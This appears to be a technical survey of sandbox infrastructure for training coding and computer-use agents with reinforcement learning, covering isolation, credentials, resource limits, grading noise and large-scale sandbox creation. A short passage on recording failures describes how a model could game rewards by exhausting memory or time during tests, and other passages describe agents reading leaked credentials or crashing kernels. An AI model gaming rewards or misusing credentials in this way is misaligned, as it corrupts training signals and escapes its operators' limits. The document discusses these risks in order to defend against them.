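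CUA-Sandbox, which is for agents that operate websites and desktop applications, lets attempts share running programs. For example, eight attempts can use the same web server while the system directs each one's reads and writes to its own version of the database and files. With eight environments running, the system completed up to 6.2 times as many rollouts in a given time as Docker and used up to 9.2 times less memory per environment. Agents trained with the two systems had similar final scores, 26.0% and 25.5%, on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks.

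Isolating the attempts then depends on listing everything the application can change, as Yan, Jiao and colleagues acknowledge. If the developers forget a cache, one attempt may see another's actions. In their results, one model, without further training, scored 34.4% on OSWorld in CUA-Sandbox and 24.4% in Docker. Changing the sandbox should not raise a model's score that much, so the two environments may not have behaved identically.

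### The case for stronger walls

The Chinese technology company Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for agent training. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026) explain in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* that the company chose gVisor partly to protect the host's kernel. gVisor also runs on ordinary virtual machines. They state that microVMs cost more because they need physical machines, although Yan and colleagues tested a microVM system inside virtual machines.

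The main risk of gVisor is that a correct solution may fail, and so receive the wrong reward, because gVisor behaves differently from Linux. To measure this, Tencent ran 74,379 test cases both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in containers. After Tencent fixed the problems it found, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%.

One of those problems made tmux, a program that manages terminal sessions, use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Other failures only seemed to be caused by gVisor. For example, an Android project's build often failed in gVisor, but it also failed in five of seven runs in an ordinary container. The build contained a timing error that gVisor's slower system calls made more likely to occur.

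A task can pass in one sandbox and fail in another even when the total pass rates are nearly equal. On one dataset, the pass rate was three percentage points higher in gVisor than in containers, which suggests that some tests give inconsistent results. On Terminal-Bench 2, two of the 89 tasks that passed in containers still failed in gVisor. Each task forms its own group in training, so developers would have to find such tasks individually and fix or remove them.

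The company Reflection also began with gVisor for all the sandboxes it used to train Beam, an open model, on more than 100 million rollouts. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), some complex tasks, including ones with several containers, ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs. Reflection moved those tasks to Kata Containers because a real Linux kernel runs them more faithfully, not for stronger security. Tencent may have had less trouble because its tests covered different tasks, namely code execution and software projects.

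DeepSeek's DSec offers four kinds of sandbox, and whoever sets up the task chooses among them. Short scripts, such as answers to contest problems, run in reused containers. Most software tasks get their own containers, security tasks usually get a microVM, and tasks that need Android or heavy graphics get a full virtual machine. DSec runs its containers inside virtual machines, so a container that crashes its kernel should not bring down the whole physical machine.

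Stronger isolation reduces how many sandboxes fit on a machine. Huang and colleagues report stable operation with 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. One reason is that each microVM may keep its own in-memory copy of files that the host already holds. In a test, letting microVMs share those copies reduced peak memory use by 40.2%.

Amazon's Sandman still uses ordinary containers, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that these protect against a malicious workload on the same machine. MicroVMs would need physical machines or support for virtualization inside virtual machines. gVisor only partly supports the packet filter that Sandman uses to block outbound traffic, so switching to it for stronger kernel isolation might require redesigning the network rules.

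*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed of single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers under Kubernetes and cloud virtual machines. The hosted sandbox started fastest, but all five authors work at Daytona, a sandbox vendor. For a trivial command, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. On a workload that copied a repository, applied a patch and ran tests, the gap between the virtual machine and the hosted sandbox shrank to a factor of 1.9.

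For attempts with 150 actions, the slowest option took 42.5 seconds and the fastest 23.4, not counting the model's time. Over a million attempts, the difference adds up to 5,316 hours of worker time. The 19-second difference is about 2% of the 15-minute average attempt that Du and colleagues measured.

MicroVMs can start quickly, even though cloud virtual machines start slowly. In Amazon's tests, a system that restores microVMs from snapshots created one in 0.08 seconds, while Sandman took 2.18 seconds to create a larger container. About a fifth of the microVMs needed a second try at their first command, but all were working within 0.33 seconds.

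Containers or lighter isolation are probably enough for ordinary Python repositories in a single training job. The case for a separate kernel is stronger when tasks involve attacking software or changing the operating system, because the agent will run commands that could crash or exploit a kernel.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Even a strongly isolated sandbox offers little protection if it contains a credential that works outside it. A *credential* is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of identity. An agent can read any credential in its files or environment settings, then use it in a way nobody intended or print it to a log.

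By default, Kubernetes gives each pod a token for the cluster's control interface, so a sandbox can hold a credential that nobody requested. If the account behind the token has broad permissions, a program in the pod could list, start or delete other pods. Sandman's sandboxes have no such token. The training job has an account, kept outside the sandboxes, that can create and delete pods in its own namespace but cannot create network policies.

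Cloud machines have a *metadata service*, an internal address where programs can request information and temporary credentials. Yan and colleagues found that sandboxes without outbound rules could obtain the token needed to query this service. They chose not to test whether those sandboxes could then obtain credentials. Sandman's outbound rules now block the address.

Some tasks need access to a service that requires a key, such as a private package server. A *proxy*, a program that forwards requests, can hold the key outside the sandbox. The agent sends a request without the key, and the proxy checks the request, adds the key and passes it on. This lets the agent use the service but prevents it from copying the key and using it elsewhere. The agent could still misuse the service through the proxy, so the proxy should limit which requests it accepts and how many.

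In Sandman, the program that manages the agent's turns runs outside the sandbox and sends its model calls through a local proxy, so the sandbox doesn't need a key for the model.

Another way to avoid giving the agent's sandbox a credential is to do the step that needs it before the agent starts. Some Beam tasks run several containers inside one sandbox. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the host machine supplies the container images as read-only folders, so the sandbox needs no credentials to download them from the image registry.

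Credentials can also remain in an image after someone has deleted them. If one build step copies a key into a layer and a later step deletes it, the deletion only hides the key. Anyone who can download the image can still recover the key from the earlier layer.

If a sandbox needs a credential, that credential should give as little access as possible for as short a time as possible. A rollout that has to read one private repository could receive a read-only token for that repository, valid until the rollout's time limit. But short lifetimes can interrupt work. During Beam's training, some of the system's own credentials expired mid-run and crashed the job. Reflection wrote a fix that retried the failed requests, but the fix missed the release, and engineers had to add it during the run.

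### When another workload could send commands

A sandbox also has to check who is sending it commands. Sandman's execd receives commands over the network, and earlier versions required no credential. Amazon had blocked outbound traffic from some sandboxes, but other programs could still connect to them. As a result, Yan and colleagues were able to run commands in sandboxes on other machines during their live check, using an unrelated test pod of their own.

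The four large training campaigns, which created 3.1 million sandboxes, had no protection against this. Yan and colleagues saw no misuse, but they did not audit for it, and execd kept no request records that would show whether any had happened.

Execd now requires a token with every request except health checks. Each sandbox has its own token, which limits the damage if one leaks. An agent could probably find its sandbox's token, because the model's commands run as root alongside execd, but that token works only on the sandbox the agent already controls. If the whole job shared one token, the agent could use it to reach the other attempts and the grading sandboxes.

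Network rules add a second check by allowing only the training job's pods and the host machine to connect to execd. Separate programs install these rules before execd starts, and the container that runs the model's commands cannot change them. In Amazon's tests, the inbound and outbound rules together raised median sandbox creation time from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. DeepSeek also restricts connections by keeping its training servers and sandboxes on separate networks, joined only by a gateway that forwards requests.

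## How much agents use, and how limits change their results, 2025 to 2026

Separate sandboxes keep attempts out of one another's files, but attempts on the same machine still share its processors and memory. Limits set too high leave machines idle and limits set too low can cause correct work to fail, so choosing a limit starts with measuring what agents use.

### Average use is low

In a week of production data from early 2026, Huang and colleagues found that about 90% of sandboxes on DeepSeek's DSec platform averaged no more than 5% of the CPU they had requested. Median lifetimes were 15 to 17 minutes, but the longest-lived 1% lasted more than three hours and held memory the whole time.

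Amazon's measurements are similar. Yan and colleagues sampled 198 sandboxes over 14 days and found that CPU use averaged 10.5% of the amount requested and memory use 1.9%, or about 156 MiB in a standard 8 GiB sandbox. Most of the CPU goes unused because a sandbox spends 74–91% of its time waiting for the model.

These averages are a poor guide to setting a sandbox's memory limit. A test suite that needs 4 GB for two seconds fails under a lower limit, even if the sandbox uses little memory the rest of the time.

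### Short peaks in memory

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded CPU and memory use every second while coding agents worked on software tasks with no resource limits. Of the 144 runs, 33 used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash. The program that ran the agent's turns was inside the container and needed about 185 MB of memory. Running tests and installing packages raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for a second or two.

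In the most extreme case, a task from a medical-imaging library, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average. Most sudden rises in memory use came from tool calls. With Haiku, tool calls took up 28.5% of the time but accounted for 98.5% of the bursts above 300 MB. With GLM, they took up 35.8% of the time and accounted for 67.3% of these bursts.

Peak memory is hard to predict from past runs. It ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks and had almost no correlation with the number of turns. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. Agents also reran tests repeatedly, and memory from earlier runs sometimes stayed in use, up to 502 MB. A memory limit that is high enough for the first test run may therefore be too low for later ones.

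*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes general-purpose sandboxes that use about 50 MB of memory when idle and 200 MB at their peak. Running 512 of them takes about 5% of the memory on a machine with 2 TB.

### A reserved amount and a ceiling

A sandbox can have two settings for each resource. The *reservation* is the amount the scheduler sets aside for the sandbox on a machine, whether or not it gets used. The *ceiling* is the most the sandbox may use. Kubernetes calls these the request and the limit. When a sandbox reaches its CPU ceiling, the kernel slows it down, but when it reaches its memory ceiling, the kernel usually kills a process.

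If an operator sets the memory reservation and the memory limit to the same value, the kernel kills programs during brief peaks when that value is based on typical use, and most of the reserved memory sits idle when it is based on peak use. The medical-imaging task shows the difference on a machine with 128 GB.

| Reservation | Ceiling | Sandboxes that fit by reservation | At the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
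| 264 MB | 264 MB | About 480 | The kernel kills a process |
| 4,060 MB | 4,060 MB | 31 | The task runs, but on average over 90% of its reserved memory is idle |
| 300 MB | 4,500 MB | About 420 | The task runs unless too many sandboxes peak together |

Zheng and colleagues propose setting limits for each command instead of the whole sandbox. Their prototype puts every shell command in its own control group and lets the agent state in advance whether the command will need a lot of memory. When memory runs short, the prototype first slows low-priority commands. If the kernel still has to kill a command, the agent receives a message giving the command's peak memory use and suggesting a smaller job.

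A test of the prototype replayed three recorded runs that together needed about 1,233 MB of memory on a budget of 1,100 MB. The kernel killed one run when the prototype was not used, but all three finished when it was, with the high-priority run taking 2.8% longer. Because the test used recordings, it does not show whether a live agent would act on the message.

### When extra memory makes a task easier

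Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Gian Segato, 2026) describes how equal settings distorted a test of finished models. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, on a Kubernetes cluster. Its scores did not match the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of sandbox errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

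Each task has a recommended amount of CPU and memory. Anthropic's cluster reserved that amount for each attempt and allowed no more, so a brief spike in memory use could end the attempt. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let sandboxes temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same model, tasks and agent program under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

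| Resources allowed | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No ceiling | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. The success rate barely changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

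Above that point, the error rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so more than 2 points of the gain must have come from something other than avoided crashes. The extra resources had also made the benchmark easier. Anthropic found that agents were now solving tasks in ways that had not been possible before, by installing large packages, starting resource-intensive subprocesses and running test suites that needed a lot of memory.

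In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some agents first install several large Python packages, which works under a generous memory limit but runs out of memory under a tight one before the agent has written any of its solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with only Python's standard library and can succeed under either limit. Training under a tight limit would reward the second approach more often. That may be desirable if the model will later work on small machines, but otherwise it teaches the model to avoid tools it could have used.

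The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 227 problems and found that five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Variation between runs could easily hide a difference of that size. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are documented and matched.

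### The same patch with a different verdict

Limits can also change the result after the agent has finished. To measure this, Yan and colleagues graded the known correct patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified while varying eight conditions:

- the CPU quota and the number of cores the tests could use
- the memory limit and the amount of shared memory
- outbound network access and the user account
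- the time zone and the *hash seed*, a number that can affect the order in which Python processes some data

Testing every combination of two values for each condition would have taken 256 setups. The study used 16, chosen so that the effect of each condition could still be separated from the combined effects of any two others, and graded each patch twice in each setup.

The verdict stayed the same for 481 patches and changed with the conditions for 15. Of the remaining four, two failed consistently because of faults in their task images and two gave inconsistent results. Blocking outbound traffic caused 11 of the 15 changes, and CPU restrictions caused the other four. Some tests evidently need the internet or more than one core even when the code is correct. Amazon had not trained on any of these 15 tasks in its large campaigns.

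The memory limit changed none of those verdicts, even though the tighter limit was only 2 GiB for most tasks. Memory mattered more in SWE-Gym, where 22 tasks from modin, a library for large data tables, ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB. In a wider check of 2,401 SWE-Gym tasks, there were 115 (4.8%) where the verdict on the correct patch depended on the conditions.

Forgetting to set a time limit can have the same effect as setting it too low. In one of Amazon's grading setups, the request to run the tests did not specify a time limit, so Sandman's command program applied its default of 300 seconds and cut off the tests for some correct patches. Those patches passed when Amazon graded them again with the intended limit of 1,800 seconds.

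The model learns nothing from a task whose correct patch can never pass. If the patch passes only on some machines, training can reward or discourage the same work depending on where the grader ran.

### Promising more than the machine has

Because most sandboxes are idle most of the time, an operator can *overcommit* a machine by promising its sandboxes more total CPU or memory than the machine has. At its busiest, one section of DSec ran about 380,000 sandboxes on 30,000 cores and 250 TB of memory, or about 0.08 cores and 0.66 GB per sandbox. If every sandbox had requested four cores and 4 GiB, as in Huang and colleagues' sample request, DeepSeek would have promised about 50 times the CPU and 6.5 times the memory it had.

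Overcommitting memory works as long as peaks rarely coincide. If 100 sandboxes each use 0.25 GB but need 4 GB for 2% of the time, reserving enough for every peak would take 400 GB. If the peaks are independent, more than seven sandboxes peak at once only about 0.1% of the time, so 51 GB is nearly always enough. But 0.1% of the time is almost a second in every 15 minutes, which can be long enough for the kernel to kill a process. The peaks are also not fully independent, because attempts at the same task often start together and run the same tests.

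DSec's admission check goes by what a machine is using, not by what it has promised, and three further methods make overcommitment workable.

The most effective of these methods for reducing peak memory is to let microVMs share the host's *page cache*, the memory where a kernel keeps copies of files it has read. This cut peak memory by 40.2%, but peak CPU use rose from 26.5% to 41.4% in the same test. Each microVM also needs bookkeeping memory equal to 1/64 of the shared disk's size, or 2 GB for a 128 GB disk. DeepSeek therefore shares only the read-only layers this way.

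Another method returns idle memory to the host. When a program in a microVM frees memory, the host does not normally get it back. DSec's microVMs report their free memory so that the host can reuse it, and they drop cached files that have not been read recently. In the test, this reduced total memory use over time by 21.2% but hardly changed peak use.

DSec divides sandboxes into urgent and ordinary ones when it allocates CPU time. Ordinary sandboxes run at *idle priority*, which means they get a processor only when no urgent task needs it. But a modern core often runs two programs at once on shared circuits, so an ordinary sandbox can still slow an urgent one on the same core. DSec therefore also stops ordinary sandboxes from sharing a core with an urgent one.

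Huang and colleagues ran a chess-playing agent on a machine where ordinary work took up half the capacity. Each agent step took 45.2% longer than on a machine without other work. Idle priority alone reduced step time by at most 3.4%, but keeping ordinary work off the shared cores cut the slowdown to 17.3%. The remaining slowdown came mainly from lower clock speeds and competition for cache and memory bandwidth.

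Slowdowns of this size can make a command time out. Under a 60-second limit, a command that takes 45 seconds on a quiet machine would still finish with a 17.3% slowdown, in about 53 seconds, but would fail with a 45.2% slowdown because it would need about 65 seconds.

Overcommitting memory also requires a control on how fast memory use grows. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports that in its tests, every task succeeded even when agents' combined memory demand reached 8.6 times the available memory. With this control turned off and a budget of 8 GB, the system ran out of memory three times and took 44.3% longer to finish.

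### Why Amazon reserves everything

Amazon sets each Sandman sandbox's reservation equal to its ceiling, so it does not overcommit. The same arrangement caused trouble for Anthropic, but Amazon sets the ceiling far above typical use, and most sandboxes never come near it. The tasks from modin are an exception.

Reserving all the memory promised to each attempt leaves a lot of it idle, but prevents one attempt from using up memory promised to another. The idle memory matters less to Amazon than it might to others, because Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes in three of their four large campaigns cost only 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs. Halving the number of sandbox machines would therefore save an amount equal to at most 2% of the GPU bill.

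Sandboxes can make up a much larger share of the cost when the model is cheap to run. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. CPU and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna. These runs used finished models and involved no training, so the shares are not directly comparable with Amazon's. Still, the case for overcommitting probably strengthens as models get cheaper.

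### When speed is part of the reward

Competition for CPU distorts results most when the reward depends on how fast a program runs. Li and colleagues repeatedly scored the same finished programs from AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents make algorithms faster, under different rules for sharing a machine. When the machine reserved each sandbox's full request, rescoring changed the reward by an average of 1%, with a standard deviation of 5%. When the machine admitted sandboxes based on measured use, a rule similar to DSec's, rescoring raised the reward by an average of 77%, with a standard deviation of 278%, across 32 tasks.

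Some rewards rose and others fell. AlgoTune compares a program's running time with that of a reference version, and competition for the processor can slow either one.

The group comparison would amplify such errors. If all eight attempts at a task produce equally fast programs but the grader mismeasures one as slightly faster, that attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. The size of the error hardly matters, because the formula divides by the group's standard deviation.

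TideSand, the system that Li and colleagues built, avoids most of this by delaying commands instead of slowing them down. When the model asks to run a command, TideSand holds back the request until

U + P + r ≤ 0.7 × C

where U is the number of cores in use, P the number promised to commands that have only just started, r the number the new command will probably need, and C the total. On a 56-core machine with 30 cores in use and 4 promised, a command that will probably need 8 has to wait, because 42 is more than 39.2. The agent cannot distinguish the wait from a slow model, and the command's own running time stays accurate. TideSand bases its prediction on the sandbox's last three demanding commands.

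Rewards with TideSand were on average 4% lower than under full reservation, and the differences had a standard deviation of 14%. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservation did. The experiments replayed recorded runs and did not include training. A training system would have to exclude waiting time from any elapsed-time limit on the rollout.

A simpler option is to reserve hardware only when measuring performance. DSec gives performance-sensitive GPU tests exclusive use of a GPU, or an isolated part of one, and lets less sensitive tests share GPUs.

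### Endless output and a crashed kernel

Some accidents are hard to predict from average CPU and memory use. One agent on DSec used hardly any memory while filling tens of gigabytes with the output of `yes`. The output piled up because DSec recorded everything a command printed so that the training program could collect it later.

Yan and colleagues tested Sandman with a similarly large output. An older version of its command program kept all the output in memory, reached a 2 GiB limit and failed after 9.6 seconds. The current version, which caps how much it keeps, read 5,264 MiB and stopped the command normally at its 20-second timeout. At that speed, an uncapped log would pass 10 GB in under 40 seconds, so a time limit alone is not enough to contain the output.

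An agent's ordinary `grep` file search crashed a kernel on DSec. The file that triggered the bug was in `/proc`, a folder whose contents the kernel generates when a program reads them. Another agent was assigned to attack a separate virtual machine but ran the attack in its own container and crashed that container's kernel.

No CPU or memory limit would reliably have prevented either crash, because the commands that caused them used little CPU or memory. Huang and colleagues state that DSec's file and network restrictions are not a general defence against kernel bugs either.

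### Setting a limit from measured use

The measurements above suggest a procedure for choosing a memory limit. The same steps work for CPU and time.

1. Run the known correct patches and a sample of the model's own attempts with a very high ceiling on machines that have memory to spare. Record the kernel's own figure for peak memory, because a reading taken once a second can miss a short peak.
2. Group the results by repository or type of task. A single limit for everything would be too low for modin or wastefully high for a small command-line tool.
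3. Set the reservation a little above typical use and the ceiling above the highest peak that useful work reached. If sandboxes for one repository usually hold 300 MB and the largest successful test run needed 2.4 GB, 512 MB and 3 GB would be reasonable starting values.
4. Run the same tasks several times with the ceiling at the reservation and again at the proposed value. Anthropic recommends choosing the two so that the scores differ by no more than ordinary noise. If the higher value clearly raises the score, decide whether the model should have those resources in its work, and then keep the setting fixed across all runs in a sweep.
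5. Load a machine with as many sandboxes as the plan allows and repeat the test. A ceiling that works for one sandbox on an empty machine may fail when forty run their tests together.
6. Measure again during training, because the model's habits change and its attempts often get longer.

In Anthropic's test on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended amount met the condition in step 4. The multiple for other tasks needs to be measured separately.

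Before each grading, the system should also check that the sandbox has the chosen settings. Sandman's check found 116 cases, from 85 sandboxes, in which the declared and actual memory limits differed, one being 8 GiB and the other 16 GiB.

### Recording which limit caused a failure

A test run that the kernel stops early can look like an ordinary failed test. Sandman grades again if it recognises an infrastructure failure, but it scores failed tests as 0, so the score depends on whether it recognises the cause. The system should therefore save with every reward the exit status, the kernel's count of memory kills, the time the processes spent waiting for a CPU, and the name of the machine.

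| What the records show | Probable cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The tests finished and some failed, with no sign of a limit | Wrong answer | Score 0 |
| The kernel killed a process at the sandbox's memory ceiling during grading | Ceiling too low, or a wasteful patch | Grade again with twice the memory |
| The machine ran out of memory while the sandbox was below its ceiling | Too much overcommitment | Grade again on another machine |
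| The tests timed out after long waits for a CPU | Busy machine | Grade again on a quiet machine |
| The tests timed out with a CPU available throughout | Slow patch, or a time limit that is too short | Compare with the time the correct patch needs |
| The actual settings differ from the declared ones | Configuration error | Correct the settings and grade again |

If the memory limit is part of the task, a memory kill while the agent is still working should return an error message that names the limit and let the agent continue, since finding a method that uses less memory is part of what it has to learn. The final tests then decide the reward.

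Discarding every attempt that hit a limit would let a model avoid a score of 0 by writing patches that use up memory during the tests, much as it could by running slow commands until time ran out. Grading the patch again with more memory mostly prevents the memory exploit. If the patch passes, the original limit was probably too low, though a developer may still want to penalise a patch that uses far more memory than the correct one. If it fails again, and the known correct patch passes with memory to spare under the original limit, the attempt should score 0.

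Counting these failures by task and by machine helps find their cause. If all eight attempts at a task run out of memory on eight different machines, the task probably needs a higher memory limit. If attempts at many unrelated tasks fail on the same machine, that machine is probably faulty or holding too many sandboxes.

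## Starting and removing sandboxes by the million, 2026

A cluster with plenty of free CPU and memory can still fail to start sandboxes. Starting each one requires services that all jobs on the cluster share, and a burst of requests can overload those services.

Bursts are normal in this kind of training. Huang and colleagues report that one section of DeepSeek's DSec platform starts about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, and Tan and colleagues report millions a day at Tencent. Three million a day averages about 35 per second, but DSec's creation rate can exceed 5,000 per second. Yan and colleagues describe an Amazon campaign that averaged 1.8 requests per second, in which one run started 64 rollouts within a second. The burst of 132 requests mentioned earlier came when two runs started together, and two starts of that size would explain nearly all of it.

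### The steps before a sandbox can run a command

Amazon's Sandman has three parts. The *provider*, a library inside the training job, creates and deletes sandboxes. Execd runs commands inside each one. An optional *pool* keeps sandboxes ready in advance. Starting a sandbox takes six steps:

1. The provider sends a request to the Kubernetes API server, the program that handles all changes to the cluster.
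2. The API server passes the request to *admission webhooks*, separate programs that check it against the cluster's rules and may alter it.
3. The scheduler picks a machine.
4. The network software gives the sandbox an address.
5. The machine downloads the task image, unless it already has a copy, and starts the container.
6. The provider checks that execd responds.

Spare CPU and memory help mainly with the third step. In one incident at Amazon, an evaluation sent requests as fast as it could and overwhelmed the webhook service, which ran as a single copy with 384 MiB of memory. Other jobs on the cluster could not get sandboxes either. The incident lasted about an hour and a half, had a failure rate of about 85%, and wasted up to 1,145 GPU-hours. Amazon now runs three larger copies of the service on separate machines and limits how fast Sandman sends requests.

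Webhooks also caused most of the sandbox failures in one of the four large campaigns. Of about 40,000 recorded failures, 99.5% were server errors during sandbox creation. In the error records that Yan and colleagues examined in full, the cause was webhooks that the API server could not reach, including one belonging to Kueue, the queueing system.

Extra objects in the cluster can also slow every new sandbox. Amazon once gave each agent slot a Kubernetes Service, a stable network name that forwards traffic to a pod. By default, Kubernetes gives each new container environment variables for every Service in its namespace. One namespace held 3,255 Services, most of them from another group of agents, enough to add about 23,400 variables to every container. Sandman now turns this feature off and connects to sandboxes by their addresses. For sandboxes already running, the median wait for a first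 command was 2.3 seconds through Services and 0.05 seconds by address.

### Pacing requests with a token bucket

Sandman's provider limits its requests with a *token bucket*. The bucket gains r tokens per second and can hold at most b. Each request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, requests wait for new tokens. In any period of t seconds, the provider can therefore send at most

b + r × t

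requests. The rate r protects the shared services from sustained load, while b lets a small group of requests through without delay.

Sandman's default rate is 20 requests per second. If the bucket held 40 tokens, the first 40 requests in a burst of 132 would go out immediately and the other 92 over the next 4.6 seconds.

Pacing requests delays large batches. At 10 requests per second, the last of 1,000 sandboxes waits about 100 seconds for its turn, and the median wait is about 50 seconds. However, a request that the cluster rejects also has to wait, and rejecting it uses some of the cluster's capacity.

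Amazon tested pacing by increasing the number of live sandboxes in steps, at 20 to 25 new ones per second. The test reached 11,858 live sandboxes at once. Across this test and some additional checks, none of the 38,377 creation requests had an admission error. The sandboxes were very small, each with a tenth of a CPU, 128 MiB of memory and a 43 MB image already stored on the machines. Earlier versions of Sandman had failed some requests at 100 to 200 per second.

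Agent Sandbox, an open-source sandbox manager for Kubernetes, paces creation differently. According to its guide for reinforcement learning, it prepares large numbers of sandboxes in groups of at most 1,000 and waits until a whole group is ready before starting the next. Unlike a token bucket with a fixed rate, this method slows down automatically when the cluster does, but one slow sandbox can delay the next group.

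### Retries that don't repeat the burst

Clients usually retry a refused request. If the cluster refuses 1,000 requests at once and the clients all retry one second later, they overload it again. To prevent this, *exponential backoff* lengthens the delay after each refusal, and *jitter* makes the delay random. For example, a client might pick a random delay of up to 1 second after the first refusal, then up to 2, 4 and 8 seconds. By the fourth retry, the 1,000 requests would arrive at about 125 per second.

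Sandman uses both methods and makes every retry take a token from the bucket, so retries cannot push a provider above its rate. Sandman retries only when the API server returns a "too many requests" error or a webhook times out. After other errors, the sandbox may already exist, so the provider has to check before creating another.

Before it built Sandman, Amazon had seen the harm uncontrolled retries can cause. It first ran its sandboxes on a hosted service, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter. By default, an account was limited to 1,000 open sessions and to 30 calls per second each for starting sessions, stopping them and running commands. The service offered one sandbox size and did not accept custom task images.

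Amazon obtained higher limits for starting sessions and running commands, but not for stopping sessions. When many Python and mathematics rollouts ended together, stop requests reached about 117 per second, and rollouts timed out. Some sessions received between 8 and 13 stop requests each. If that was typical, first attempts made up 9 to 15 requests per second, well within the limit, and retries caused most of the excess. The limit on open sessions would also have been too low for Amazon's largest campaign, which later needed up to 1,728 rollouts in progress at once.

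### Spreading sandboxes over machines

Pacing limits how fast requests arrive but not where the sandboxes go. Amazon's network software keeps a small stock of spare addresses on each machine. If many sandboxes start on the same machine, they can use up this stock and have to wait for more, even when other machines have spare addresses.

Yan and colleagues tested this with two batches of 1,000 sandboxes at 10 per second, on a cluster with 375 suitable machines. In the first batch, Sandman set a soft limit of two on the difference in sandbox count between any two machines, which the scheduler could exceed if necessary. The second batch used the scheduler's normal rules.

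| | Spread out | Normal placement |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used | 375 | 72 |
| Most sandboxes from the batch on one machine | 3 | 65 |
| Sandboxes whose first address request failed | 0 | 254 |
| Time within which 99% were ready, after the pacing wait | 8 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Median wait, including pacing | 56.2 seconds | 61.8 seconds |

All the sandboxes started eventually, and the median wait hardly changed because pacing accounted for 50 seconds of it. Spreading mainly helped the slowest sandboxes, which matter most when a group of rollouts has to finish before the model can learn from it.

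The evidence comes from only two batches, run three minutes apart, and cluster conditions may have changed between them. Yan and colleagues had planned twelve but stopped after two, under a rule that protected other jobs on the cluster. Spreading can also require more downloads. In the first batch, 263 machines had to download the image, while every machine in the second already had it.

### How DSec chooses a machine

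A request to DSec for a sandbox first goes to an access service, which checks who sent it and whether they have permission. A *placement engine*, rather than Kubernetes, then picks a machine, and a program on that machine, the *edge*, creates the sandbox.

The placement engine first rules out machines that are unhealthy or lack something the task needs, such as a GPU. It then samples a few of the remaining machines at random and picks the least loaded. Sampling helps because load reports are always slightly out of date. If several placement engines used the same reports to find the least loaded machine in the whole cluster, they would all send their sandboxes to the same machine.

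A small sample is usually enough to avoid the busiest machines. A sandbox lands on a machine in the busiest tenth only if every machine in the sample is in that tenth. The chance is about 10% with a sample of one machine, 1% with two and 0.1% with three. Each placement engine also adds its own recent choices to the load reports, so it doesn't keep picking a machine it has just filled.

The edge makes the final capacity check, and if it rejects the sandbox, the placement engine tries another machine. The placement engine can therefore work quickly from approximate data, because a wrong choice leads to another attempt rather than an overloaded machine.

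DSec can also add copies of most of its services when demand grows. Each sandbox's identifier contains the name of the machine it runs on, so any copy of the request server can forward a command without looking up the machine in a central record.

While training its Beam model, Reflection needed to create sandboxes faster than a single Kubernetes control plane could manage, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. It therefore spread them over more than 20 clusters in two clouds. A gateway ranks the clusters for each task and keeps the same ranking for repeated attempts, so these tend to go where the task's image is already stored. When a cluster gets too busy, the gateway uses the next one in the ranking. As on DSec, the receiving cluster can still refuse the sandbox.

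At busy times, DSec can send a task to rented cloud machines only if DeepSeek has copied the task's image there. DeepSeek found that 30 TB of image data covers 70% of its container tasks. In one section of the platform, 200 rented machines handle about 30% of the demand that exceeds its own capacity at peak times. The other tasks wait for DeepSeek's own machines.

### Ten thousand requests at once

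Yan and colleagues compared Sandman with three open-source systems by sending each one 10,000 requests at once from 16 client programs. Sandman, Agent Sandbox and OpenSandbox ran in turn on the same 40 machines, each with 96 virtual CPUs. Every sandbox had a quarter of a CPU, 1 GiB of memory and an image already stored on the machine. A sandbox counted as ready once it had run a command, and the client deleted it 60 seconds later.

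| System | Sandboxes ready | Time until half were ready | Time until all were ready | Left running when the clients ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Sandbox, default client | 1,124 | | | 2,570 |
| with retries | 6,459 | | | 2,913 |
| with retries and pacing | 10,000 | 224 seconds | 576 seconds | 0 |
| with retries, pacing and spreading | 10,000 | 198 seconds | 547 seconds | 0 |
| Sandman, default settings | 10,000 | 116 seconds | 308 seconds | 0 |

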